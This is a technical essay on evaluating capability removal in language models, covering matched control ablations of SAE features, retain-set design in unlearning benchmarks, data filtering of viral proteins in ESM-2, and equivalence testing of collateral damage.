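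The usual measure of balance is the standardized mean difference, the gap between the two sets' averages divided by the standard deviation. Statisticians often look for a value below 0.1. But two sets can match on every average and still disturb the model differently, because features chosen for one topic tend to fire together and may point in similar directions. Nine equally strong features that fire together, with an average cosine of 0.1 between their directions, move an activation 1.34 times as far as nine perpendicular ones. It is therefore worth comparing the average length of the whole vector that each ablation removes.

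### The reconstruction as the baseline

An SAE rebuilds each activation only approximately. Let h be the original activation, D(z) the version rebuilt from the features, and e = h − D(z) the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. If a researcher sets feature j to zero and passes the rebuilt activation on, the rest of the model receives

D(z) − zⱼdⱼ = h − e − zⱼdⱼ

where zⱼ is the feature's activation and dⱼ its direction. Compared with h, this activation lacks both the feature and the error e. To isolate the feature, Hoang and colleagues compared the ablated run with a run on D(z), so that the two differed only in feature j.

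The wrong baseline can make a good control look almost as harmful as the targeted ablation. Suppose a model scores 60 percent intact, 52 on the reconstruction, 49 after the targeted ablation and 51 after the control ablation. Relative to the intact model, the targeted ablation lowers the score by 11 points and the control by 9. Relative to the reconstruction, the drops are 3 points and 1 point. The gap is 2 points in both cases, but a reader who saw only 11 and 9 would conclude that the choice of features hardly mattered.

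Researchers can also add the reconstruction error e back after the ablation. The model then receives h − zⱼdⱼ, and the correct baseline is the original activation h. Hoang and colleagues did this when they measured accuracy. Both designs remove the same vector, but from different starting points, and their effects can differ because later layers are nonlinear. Adding the error back seems preferable for capability removal because it tests the model as people use it. A developer who would deploy the model with the reconstruction should also count the fall from 60 to 52 as collateral damage.

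### Nine features against twenty control sets

Hoang and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B on four tasks that depend on information in the prompt. In one, the prompt assigns labels to groups of trigger words, and the model has to give the right label when a group appears again. For each task, they selected the SAE features that were active across nearly all examples and ablated them together at the last position of the prompt. They repeated the ablation with 20 control sets of the same size and similar activation frequency and strength. They used three kinds of SAE, which differ in how they keep the number of active features low.

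Accuracy in percent after targeted ablation and, on average, after matched ablation:

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a sequence earlier | 95.7 / 98.3 | 65.1 / 95.7 | 64.3 / 95.8 |
| Give the label for trigger words | 76.5 / 93.4 | 18.4 / 93.6 | 19.9 / 94.7 |
| Complete a rule about invented words | 71.3 / 94.4 | 47.1 / 95.7 | 17.9 / 92.1 |
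| Translate a word | 89.9 / 98.7 | 72.9 / 98.2 | 66.0 / 97.5 |

The intact model scores 100 percent everywhere because the test included only examples it had answered correctly. The contrast is most striking on the labeling task with the TopK SAE, where ablating 9 features cut accuracy to 18.4 percent, while ablating the controls left it at 93.6 percent. Ablating the controls lowered accuracy at least slightly in every case, so those features were active.

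The difference between targeted and control sets is too large to be due to chance. No value in a sample of 20 can lie more than about 4.25 standard deviations from the sample's mean. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the targeted result was farther than that from the control mean, so none of the 20 control sets can have done as much damage. For each of these, the rank test gives p = 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest value possible with 20 draws. The study also reports p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but these compare the targeted ablation with the intact model, so they don't test whether the choice of features matters.

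It is harder to judge how closely the controls matched the targets. The selection rule kept every feature that was active in at least 90 percent of a task's examples and met a similar threshold across prompts. If Hoang and colleagues measured frequency on those same examples, few equally frequent features can have been left to serve as controls, so most controls must have been somewhat less active than their targets. This problem arises whenever researchers select targets by frequency. It probably doesn't explain a fall to 18.4 percent, but it could explain part of a difference as small as 95.7 versus 98.3.

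The controls also do not show whether the features serve one task or several. The overlap that Hoang and colleagues report for the TopK SAE implies that four of the five copying features were also among the nine labeling features, so ablating the labeling features would probably harm copying too. Anyone who wants to remove only the labeling ability would need to test the effect on copying directly.

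### When the outcome is rare

Matched controls are less convincing when the behavior is rare. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by adding an unrelated feature's direction to its activations at every token. In 3.8 percent of responses, the model interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. They found 26 features whose activity differed between correctly paired and shuffled prompts and responses. Ablating these features lowered the rate to 2.8 percent. Ablating three control sets of 26 features, matched on activation frequency and strength, gave an average rate of 4.2 percent.

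These percentages correspond to about 185 self-corrections in 4,877 responses without ablation, 137 in 4,875 with the targeted ablation and 607 in 14,450 with the controls. If we treat the responses as independent, the 1.0-point drop has a standard error of 0.36 points and a 95 percent interval of 0.3 to 1.7 points, so the targeted ablation could have removed 8 to 45 percent of the self-corrections. The 1.4-point gap between targeted and control ablation is almost five times its standard error.

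The responses are not fully independent because they share 38 prompts and the same steering features recur. If this doubled the variance, the drop from 3.8 to 2.8 would be just under two standard errors. Restarts, successful or not, are more common and give somewhat firmer evidence. Their rate fell from 7.4 to 5.5 percent under targeted ablation and was 7.9 percent under the controls.

A bigger weakness is that there were only three control sets. Thousands of responses give a precise average effect for those three sets but little information about what a fourth would do. An average of 4.2 percent could come from one set at 2.8 and two at 4.9, in which case one of the three would have had the same effect as the targeted features. Even if none did, three sets are too few for the rank test to rule out chance.

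McKenzie and colleagues also cite a test on 20 new prompts as support for specificity. In about 239 responses per condition, the model corrected itself 12 times before ablation and 9 times after ablation of all 26 features. A difference of three responses is no evidence either way. Detecting a fall from 3.8 to 2.8 percent in four out of five experiments would take roughly 5,000 responses per condition.

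The main experiment therefore supports the modest claim that ablating these 26 features made self-correction somewhat rarer. First attempts were almost equally good in all three conditions (26.3, 27.4 and 27.1 out of 100), so general degradation is an unlikely cause. But there is only weak evidence that these features matter more for self-correction than other features with similar activity.

### Matching on the wrong text

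A match holds only for the text on which the researcher measured it. McKenzie and colleagues measured frequency and strength while the model wrote normally, then ran the ablations while steering it off topic. Their targeted features had an average activation of 0.0119 during the off-topic part of responses where the model later corrected itself, and 0.0027 in responses without self-correction. The matching did not ensure that the control features would rise in the same way. The targeted ablation therefore probably removed more activation than the control did, which may explain some of the difference in self-correction. Matching on steered text from the unablated model would have avoided this problem.

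Averaging activations before computing frequency and strength can produce poorly matched controls, even when the statistics come from the right text. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on models that process video, audio and text, then zeroed features whose activity tracked brain scans of people watching a sitcom. They matched controls using nearly the steps above, standardizing the logs of frequency and strength and greedily pairing nearest neighbors. But they computed both statistics after averaging the model's activations over segments of about 1.5 seconds, while the ablation acted on single tokens. They acknowledge that the controls carried less activation than the targeted features at token level.

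For example, suppose that in a ten-token segment, one feature has an activation of 10 on a single token and 0 on the rest, while another has an activation of 1 on every token. Both average 1 over the segment, but ablating the first causes a large change at one token, while ablating the second causes a small change at all ten. The large change may disrupt a later layer even if the small ones don't.

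In Qwen3-Omni, zeroing 98 brain-related features lowered accuracy on a multimodal benchmark from 61.3 to 51.7 percent, while zeroing their matched controls lowered it by only 0.5 points. Zhang and colleagues had grouped the features by seven brain networks, and two networks failed a balance check, with the targeted features 1.57 to 7.04 times as active as their controls. They excluded those two networks from their main test of how well the model predicts brain activity, but the accuracy test zeroed all 98 features. Some of the 9.1-point gap may therefore reflect the amount of activation removed. The gap was also only 1.7 points across five benchmarks combined, and it was close to zero in the other two models.

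### Controls that do nothing

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants. The researchers ablated each feature where it was active and measured the change in the model's logit for that word (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). They chose control features with activation strengths within a factor of two of the target's, but did not match them on frequency. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, the word's logit fell significantly more when they ablated the target than when they ablated the controls.

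Ablating the control features had almost no effect. In one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the median control ablation changed the logit by −0.00006, compared with −0.0024 for the targeted features. A fall of 0.0024 lowers a word's odds by about a quarter of a percent, which is negligible in practice but easy to distinguish from no effect. The controls probably did so little because the experiment measured the logit of one particular word where the targeted feature was active. An unrelated feature would usually be inactive there, and would be unlikely to affect that word even when active.

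Cho and colleagues recognized that their selection method might itself produce the effect. They had chosen features whose directions resembled the word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input, and removing any such direction might lower the word's score. So they built a second control from the other features whose directions were closest to the same embedding. The gap between the targeted features and this control was much smaller. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average logit change was −1.908 for the targeted features and −1.318 for the new controls, or 69 percent as much. In layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, both averaged −0.005. The targeted features still did significantly more damage in eight of the nine layers tested.

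### The price of a close match

This second control also shows that a strict caliper can leave few or no candidates. Cho and colleagues first allowed a difference of only 0.02 in cosine similarity to the word's embedding. The median targeted feature had between zero and two candidates within that limit in Gemma-2-2B, which has about 16,000 features per layer, and none in the Llama layers. The researchers had to use the nearest available features instead, with a median difference of 0.18 for Gemma and 0.51 for Llama. The Llama controls were much less aligned with the word than the targets were, so a closer match might have accounted for even more of the damage. The Gemma results suggest otherwise, because the 315 controls that did fall within 0.02 had a median effect of almost exactly zero.

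A tight caliper tends to exclude very active features, because there are few of them and a targeted one may have no close match. These features also carry a lot of the signal. Zhang and Wang examined more than 600 SAEs and found that the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input, and over 30 percent in some SAEs. If a developer plans to ablate 26 features and only 15 have matches, the matched comparison covers only those 15, and the other 11 may be the ones that cause the damage.

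One remedy is to repeat the comparison with several calipers. Zhang and Wang found that features with the largest share of total activation were harder to describe accurately. To test whether differences in firing frequency were responsible, they matched features on frequency using three calipers, and the deficit remained under each. An ablation study could test all the targeted features with a loose caliper, and those that can be matched more closely with a tight one. If the results differ, either the loose match was inadequate or the features excluded by the tight one affect the result, and the balance checks can help decide which.

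### Features of a comparable topic

Even a perfect match on frequency can pair features with very different content. Suppose a developer targets virology features that are active on 5 percent of tokens in virology text and 0.01 percent elsewhere. A feature for commas or citations might be active on 5 percent of tokens in both virology text and other text. Ablating it would disturb ordinary text 500 times as often as ablating a virology feature. The control would do more damage to the retain set, which would make the virology ablation look selective.

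Matching frequency on both kinds of text removes this bias but leaves few candidates, because a feature that is common in virology text and rare elsewhere is usually a virology feature. More generally, controls that match the target on everything that distinguishes it will be target features themselves. Cho and colleagues had the same difficulty, finding that features closely aligned with a word's embedding were nearly always single-word features.

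A stricter control can come from another topic instead. The developer picks a comparable subject, such as plant biology, and selects features for it with the same method and the same amount of text. The match then uses each topic's own material, so that the plant features are as frequent and strong in plant-biology text as the virology features are in virology text, and both are equally rare elsewhere. Each ablation faces both topic tests and a general one. These invented figures are drops in percentage points, on tests with the same starting score:

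| Features ablated | Virology | Plant biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Plant biology | 2 | 18 | 1 |

This pattern would be good evidence of specificity. Ablating features that matter to everything, such as the keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues found, would produce large drops across a whole row. If the virology ablation cost 6 points of general knowledge and the plant-biology ablation cost 1, then removing virology would do more collateral damage than removing a topic of that size requires. Li and Subramani follow the same logic when they compare circuits from different tasks, but they don't match on activation.

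The retained ability needs to be chosen with care here because it affects the score S. With plant biology, S would be (20 − 3) − (2 − 18) = 33 points, more than the whole loss on virology, because the control is designed to damage plant biology. With general knowledge, S is (20 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 18 points.

A topic control cannot replace the frequency-matched one. Plant-biology features are mostly inactive on virology questions, so the 2-point drop in the virology score from ablating them is nearly as uninformative as the result of a random ablation. The developer still needs controls that are active on virology text for other reasons, such as features for scientific prose, to rule out the possibility that ablating any active features would have lowered the score.

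The result also depends on which comparison topic the developer chooses. A close neighbor such as bacteriology shares concepts with virology, so damage to it may be unavoidable. A remote subject such as medieval history is easy to leave intact, so it makes almost any removal look selective. Using one near and one distant topic would show how far the damage spreads. The tests should be similarly difficult, and the facts they cover about equally common in the training data, or the comparison will partly measure how easily the model loses knowledge of each subject. The topic control takes considerably more work than matching on activation because every comparison topic needs its own text and test.

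## Choosing what the model must keep

A retain set covers only a tiny part of what a model knows, so the damage a researcher finds depends on what the set includes. An edit meant to remove virology could leave history intact but ruin bacteriology. It could also spare both subjects but damage the model's answers to any question worded like those in the forget set. It therefore helps to group the retained material by how close it is to the target and report a score for each group.

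Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built questions of this kind. One of their four forget topics is the destruction of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They wrote 16 tiers of questions at increasing distance from the disaster, as well as questions that share only the form or vocabulary of the forget set. The examples here follow theirs:

| Ring | Example | Damage it can detect |
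|---|---|---|
| Same form | How many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 meters | The model has lost a type of question, whatever the subject |
| Adjacent subject | The year of Challenger's first flight | Forgetting has spread to neighboring facts |
| Other specialist subjects | Other accidents and space missions | Detailed knowledge has suffered well beyond the topic |
| General ability | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination | General degradation |

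If the target is virology, evaluators might test whether the model keeps its knowledge of an adjacent subject, such as bacteriology, and of other specialist subjects, such as organic chemistry and contract law. Specialist questions are useful because a damaged model may lose rare facts while keeping common ones.

A stable average score in the outermost ring can hide a large loss in one small area. MMLU averages 57 subjects, so if one subject of average size fell by 30 points and the others didn't change, the total would fall by only half a point. This is how CUT could lower the MMLU score by 1.5 points in the tests by Li and colleagues while scores on introductory virology fell sharply. The same pattern appears in image classifiers. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) removed the class "aquarium fish" from a network trained on 100 classes. Several methods noticeably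 reduced accuracy on retained classes, particularly the four other kinds of fish. Those four would make up only 4 percent of an average over the 99 remaining classes.

### Questions of the same form

Damage can also spread to questions of the same type about other subjects. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on a research project, describes training a model not to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The training also weakened "Rome" as the answer for Italy, about 75 percent as much.

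Many changes to a model make "Paris" less likely here. The model could lose the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the pattern that a noun often follows "is". The effect on other capitals tended to be stronger for countries nearer to France, and it was very weak in languages with other alphabets. The project's tentative explanation is that the model mostly lost the meaning of the English word "capital" in this context. A retain set about French rivers and presidents could have missed this damage entirely, as could a general test with few questions about capitals.

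Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested which other knowledge degrades most when a model forgets a person. They removed knowledge of ten famous people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared three sets of questions that the model should still be able to answer. If the target is J. K. Rowling, the domain set covers people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain. The entity set covers people linked to her, such as Emma Watson. The syntactically similar set contains similarly worded questions about unrelated people, such as when Nelson Mandela was born.

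To build the third set, they replaced the names in the forget questions with placeholders and computed

similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to turn one question into the other) / (length of the longer question)

They grouped similar questions, kept groups of at least three, and filled the templates with names from outside the other sets. They also dropped any question that the intact model got wrong. This makes sense for measuring loss, but it means the model's score on the remaining questions cannot improve. An edit that changed answers at random would look harmful on this set even if it corrected as many answers elsewhere as it made wrong.

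Chang and Lee tuned four unlearning methods to forget roughly the same amount, with forgetting scores between 0.65 and 0.75 out of 1. They then measured the change in performance on each set as a percentage of its original score. Performance fell most on the syntactically similar questions, both for the real people and for invented authors in a second experiment. It fell about equally on the domain and entity sets. It fell more on questions close in both form and topic than on questions close in only one. Among questions of similar form, it generally fell more on those about companies, products and other non-human subjects than on those about people, although all the targets were people.

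These results leave open whether the wording causes the damage. "When was X born?" shares its wording with the forget questions, but it also asks for the same relation between a person and a date. The gap remained when Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions, which suggests that the relation matters too. The capitals example also suggests this. A researcher could separate the two explanations by testing one set of questions that changes only the relation and another that changes only the wording.

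Other studies also found that topic is a poor guide to damage. In *Designing Controllable Benchmarks for LLM Unlearning*, Xiong, Pepe and Chang scored retained news articles by the share of their people, places and other entities that also appeared in the forget set. After unlearning, performance fell more on questions with low overlap than on those with high overlap, and knowledge of general world facts sometimes improved. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* studied the reverse process, in which harmless fine-tuning brings back forgotten content, and found that similar syntax brought it back more consistently than a shared topic.

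### Retain data in training and in testing

Most fine-tuning methods train the model on retain data during removal to protect what it should keep. If the researcher tests the model on the same retain questions, the score partly measures how well the model has just learned those answers.

Peleg and colleagues show how much damage this can hide. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the Challenger disaster using an older dataset, whose own evaluation reuses the retain questions from training. Then they tested the same models on new questions. Scores are percent correct:

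| Method | Near subjects, used in training | Near subjects, held out | Challenger itself, held out | Same form, held out | General knowledge, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 36.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 86.0 |
| GradDiff | 44.9 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 26.0 | 85.0 |
| PDU | 46.4 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 87.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 84.0 |

NPO (negative preference optimization) trains a model to treat the answers it should forget as rejected ones. After this training, the model's score on the retain questions used in training nearly tripled and its general knowledge did not decline, but its accuracy on held-out questions about subjects equally close to the forgotten material fell from 36.0 to 20.8 percent. A researcher who measured only the first two would conclude that NPO had done no harm.

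Each column is based on few questions. The Challenger scores are all multiples of 4, which implies about 25 questions, while the held-out near subjects seem to have 125. If so, NPO reduced the number of correct answers on the near subjects from 45 to 26, which is hard to attribute to chance. RMU's good score on the near subjects is less impressive because it removed little of the target knowledge. The edited model still revealed every target fact when it was given a description of the disaster and asked to identify it.

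Researchers should split the retain data by fact, because a paraphrase of a training question is not a held-out question. Holding out whole subjects is safer still. Peleg and colleagues used separate questions for training and testing in the 11 nearest tiers, and kept the five most distant tiers for testing only. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025) built a separate test of 738 questions with several kinds of neighbor. For example, when the model had to forget that Adrienne Monnier was connected with Paris, they wrote three new questions about Paris. Data used to choose a learning rate or stopping point also count as training data, so a careful study needs a third set for those decisions.

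Retain training can reduce damage as well as hide it. When Peleg and colleagues switched to their own training data, which covers the rings, the average held-out retain score rose for five of six methods. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, rose from 23.8 to 45.2 percent, compared with 51.1 for the intact model. The exception was NPO, which fell from 40.8 to 39.8. In a smaller test, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced retain data about a target's neighbors with general Wikipedia text, and the score on neighbors fell from 0.584 to 0.564.

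However, according to *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, repairing a model on a retain set misses some of the disruption. The paper instead uses a technique called Disruption Masking, which blocks harmful weight changes as they arise. With either approach, developers need to score the model on held-out data to find damage that the training data did not cover.

### Questions that depend on both sets

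Held-out questions can still be too easy if each one clearly belongs to either the forget set or the retain set, because a method can then do well by recognizing the forget questions and failing only on those. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) criticized this design in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. They surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models and found that 82 percent used separate forget and retain questions.

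They began with TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns about invented authors and must then forget some of them. They asked about one forgotten and one retained author in the same prompt. A model retrained without the forgotten authors made up an answer about the forgotten one and answered correctly about the retained one. A model unlearned with preference optimization refused to answer either question. ECO uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material and corrupts the model's input when it finds one. It let the whole prompt through, and the model answered both questions in full. In other cases, ECO and preference optimization tended to treat the whole prompt as forbidden, so they scored much lower on the retained question than when it was asked alone. Gradient ascent's score changed less but was lower to begin with.

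Thaker and colleagues took the MMLU questions that serve as WMDP's retain set and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", which was irrelevant to the question. Accuracy on college biology dropped by 2 percent for the original Zephyr-7B and by 20 percent after RMU. Over all of MMLU, the drops were 12 and 27 percent. The original model is an essential control because almost half of the overall drop occurred without unlearning. The rest of the drop shows that the edited model had become more sensitive to a word associated with the forget set, which the ordinary MMLU score did not reveal.

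Thaker and colleagues also built a filter that returned a refusal whenever the name of a forgotten author appeared in the question or the model's response. It scored at least 99.7 percent on forgetting and 100 percent on retention in TOFU without changing the model. On WMDP, they found that ECO's classifier relied on a phrase that the test software added to each question to name its topic, and the names of retain topics often contained the word "college". Without the phrase, the classifier was right only 37 percent of the time. These filters may be useful products, but their scores don't measure what knowledge remains in the model.

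Several of the same researchers built a benchmark from this critique, *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025). They wrote combined questions for four existing benchmarks, including 400 for TOFU, and extended the answer swap to a list of forget-set terms and to several wrong options at once. Existing methods did much worse on these tests than on the original ones, and gradient ascent often matched or beat newer methods.

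Most of the combined questions pair two unrelated subjects, such as Harry Potter and a different fantasy series. This makes it clear what the model should answer, but it tests only whether forget-set content disrupts an unrelated answer, not whether the model still knows the adjacent subject. Peleg and colleagues test adjacent knowledge with their graded tiers, and they also test words with two uses. For example, they asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger". The intact model answered "L", but after training on the older dataset, five of the six unlearned models gave wrong or meaningless answers.

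### How the forget set changes the damage

Damage to the retain set also depends on which examples a developer uses to remove the target. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) study this choice in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, which introduces CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 songs and 50 books. A request names 50 works that a model should stop reproducing, and the developer has to turn it into training examples. This is difficult because the text of a song also appears in reviews, forum posts and computer code.

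A passage counts as extractable if the model, given 100 characters of a work, has a probability of at least 0.001 of continuing with the next 100 exactly. The near ring consists of extractable passages from songs and books that nobody asked to remove. Six standard benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, reading and code represent general ability.

One way to build the forget set was to search a large training corpus for text similar to the requested works. Another was to use the exact passages from the test, which no real developer would have but which shows what happens when the search is perfect. These are averages over three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters:

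| Forget data | Method | Fewer extractable passages, requested works (%) | Fewer extractable passages, other works (%) | General ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of pretraining text | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
| Search of pretraining text | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| Search of pretraining text | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |
| Exact test passages | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −5.1 |
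| Exact test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | +0.1 |
| Exact test passages | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.9 |

Better forget data made SimNPO much more effective, but it removed almost as much from the other works as from the requested ones. Across six models, SimNPO with the exact passages removed 99.4 percent of the extractable passages from the requested works and 86.3 percent of those from the others. RMU also suppressed about twice as many passages from both groups when it used the exact passages instead of the search, but it did less damage to general ability. General ability fell by 5.9 points with the exact passages, compared with 12.7 with the search in the table and 20.5 with a search of a different corpus, used in a later stage of training.

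UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its original outputs but with the forget answers made less likely, shows why the near ring needs its own score. Applying it to the exact passages in OLMo-3-7B left general ability 2.3 points higher, but 79.6 percent of the extractable passages from other works could no longer be extracted. All these runs used Wikipedia text as retain data, which may have protected encyclopedic knowledge better than song lyrics.

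These percentages probably exaggerate how much the model changed. A passage of 100 characters is about 25 tokens, so a rise in loss of 0.1 nats per token multiplies its probability by e^(−2.5), or about 0.08, enough to move a passage from 0.01 to below the threshold. The forget sets also differ in size, because Jha and colleagues capped the searches at 128 examples per work but used every passage in the exact set. Differences in the results could therefore come from the content of the forget set, the amount of training, or both.

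The format of the forget data also affects collateral damage. Xiong and colleagues converted the Harry Potter books into short statements of the form "entity, relation, entity" and used those for gradient ascent. Compared with using the raw text, this reduced the loss on retained material from 53.9 to 18.6 percent. Forgetting also fell, from 82.8 to 55.0 percent, so the damage was smaller partly because less was removed.

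### Viral proteins in nested tiers

Data filtering makes it possible to define the rings before training. Maiwald and colleagues did this with ESM-2, a family of models that predict hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and defined six tiers of protein, each of which contains the next:

| Tier | Contents | Sequences removed | Share of the data (%) |
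|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77 |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | 130,503 | 0.26 |
| 3 | Viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Viral pathogens of concern | Testing only | |
| 5 | Influenza A | Testing only | |

For each model size, they trained one model on the full data and one for each of tiers 0 to 3, except at the largest size, where they used only the two broadest filters. The tests used 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral held-out proteins.

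Filtering raised loss on viral proteins at every model size, especially in larger models. At 650 million parameters, removing tier 3 raised the loss by 0.102 nats, while removing tier 0, which has about 42 times as many sequences, raised it by 0.161. Filtering also hurt larger models more at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between these predictions and laboratory measurements improved by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with tier 1 removed. On non-viral proteins, it improved by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with tier 1 removed.

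The average over viruses obscures large differences between families. In the largest model with tier 1 removed, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5 percent of the added loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. The unfiltered model predicted retroviruses better than any other family, so its performance on them had further to fall. The decline on the mutation tests was also concentrated in retroviruses. The correlation fell by 0.342 on six retrovirus tests but by only 0.018 on nine tests of the family that includes influenza. Those six retrovirus tests accounted for about half of the total decline across the 31 viral tests. A developer worried about influenza would draw the wrong conclusion from the average, which is a reason to divide the forget set as carefully as the retain set.

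The narrower filters also leave other viral families in the training data, and these families can serve as a near ring. At 650 million parameters, the damage was largely limited to the removed families. Performance also fell on some retained families, but mostly on those with few test sequences, where the estimates are noisy.

On non-viral proteins, loss changed by at most 0.008 nats in either direction. Another test measured how precisely the models predicted which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. In the largest model, removing tier 1 lowered precision by 2.8 points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points on non-viral ones. The gain may be because all models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models trained slightly more on non-viral proteins.

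### Why no significant drop does not mean no damage

Maiwald and colleagues found a small change in non-viral loss and tested whether it was equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.02 nats. An ordinary significance test instead assumes that nothing changed and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A small or noisy test rarely detects a change, so failing to find a drop may only mean that the researcher looked at too few examples.

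Suppose an intact model answers 120 of 200 near-ring questions correctly and the edited model answers 112, a drop of 4 percentage points. The edited model got 24 questions wrong that the intact model had right, and corrected 16 others. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a test that uses only these changed answers to check whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. With 24 losses out of 40 changes, p is 0.13, so the drop is not statistically significant. But the 90 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 9.2 points to a gain of 1.2, so serious damage remains possible.

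An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter, and assumes that the true difference d is at least that large. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level:

- The first must reject the claim that d ≤ −m, a loss of at least the margin.
- The second must reject the claim that d ≥ +m, a gain of at least the margin.

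If both tests succeed, the difference is equivalent to zero within the margin. This happens exactly when the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −m and +m. The invented example fails for any margin below 9.2 points. A researcher who cares only about losses can run just the first test.

Equivalence takes many more questions than most retain sets have. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that the number depends on how often the two models disagree on individual questions, and not on the difficulty of the benchmark. Let q be the share of questions on which only one of the models is right. If there is truly no difference, an 80 percent chance of passing requires about

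n = 8.6 × q / m²

With 20 percent disagreement and a margin of 2 points, the comparison requires about 4,300 questions. That number rises steeply if the true difference is close to the margin.

The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models and found five pairs equivalent within 0.02 nats but all ten within 0.03. Researchers should therefore fix and justify the margin in advance. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. A wide margin can hide a real loss. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models' scores differed significantly between the languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still counted as equivalent because the margin was 10. That may suit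 a comparison of translated puzzles, but a developer might well care about a loss of 4.8 points in a retained subject.

By these standards, the protein result is strong. The rise of 0.02 nats increases perplexity by 2 percent and is about an eighth of the 0.161 nats that the broadest filter added on viral proteins in the 650-million-parameter model. With 3,000 proteins, the p-value was below 3 × 10⁻¹².

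The result still applies only to an average. Close relatives of viral proteins make up about 4 percent of the non-viral data, and the broadest filter removes them from training. If the damage fell entirely on those relatives, a rise of 0.15 nats on each would increase the non-viral average by only 0.006 nats. That is as large as any change observed under this filter, so the relatives would need their own equivalence test.

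The tiny p-value also doesn't account for differences between training runs, because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. Their test covers only variation between proteins. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, two runs of the same language model that differed only in their random seed ended 0.013 nats apart. Random variation that large could hide a real loss of 0.008 nats or create the appearance of one. Repeated runs would show whether filtering itself has an effect that small.

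### Is loss next to the target damage?

Suppose a virology removal leaves general ability intact but costs 15 points on bacteriology. Researchers disagree about whether to count that against the method.

Bushipaka and colleagues hold that unlearning should spare other abilities, even those directly related to the target. For example, a model that forgets where the historian Benedetto Varchi was born should still know everything else about Florence. Peleg and colleagues also want to keep every fact outside the target. In their view, the retain set effectively determines what the model forgets, because nothing stops the removal from spreading to facts the developer did not protect.

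Thaker and colleagues object that such a goal may be impossible. If retained questions draw on the removed data, effective unlearning should lower the score on them, as retraining without that data would. They criticize RWKU, a benchmark about celebrities, for requiring low scores on the target and high scores on its neighbors without establishing that the two are separate. None of its baseline methods achieved both. Safety is another reason to accept some loss, because a model may be able to work out a removed fact from the facts around it.

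Both sides have a point, but much of the loss near a target is avoidable. A model that had never read that Paris is the capital of France could still learn about Rome. Wybitul and colleagues compared models at the same level of forgetting. Under two methods, the model that stored the two kinds of knowledge most entangled lost about four times as much retained performance as the least entangled models, and under a third method it lost 1.3 times as much. The extra loss came from how the model stored the knowledge. In the protein models, removing some viral families did little harm to most of the others. If one intervention removes a target with less nearby loss than another does, the additional loss under the second is damage.

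A developer can often tell whether a wrong answer counts as damage by checking whether the question requires the target knowledge. If the target is the Challenger disaster, a question about the shuttle's first flight requires no fact about the disaster, so a wrong answer is damage. A question about what changed at NASA because of the disaster does require the target knowledge, so a wrong answer is expected. Other cases are ambiguous. Hu and colleagues ask whether a model with its bioweapons knowledge removed should still answer correctly when asked if Botox, which is made from botulinum toxin, is a suitable treatment for migraines. The developer should decide what the edited model ought to answer before running the test, because it is easy to call any loss intended after seeing the scores.

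## Matching facts for frequency and difficulty

A retain set can cover the right subjects and still give misleading results if its questions are easier than those in the forget set. Almost any damage to a model affects fragile abilities first, so uniform damage can look selective when the target facts are rarer or harder than the retained ones. If the target facts are more robust than the retained ones, the mismatch can hide a successful removal.

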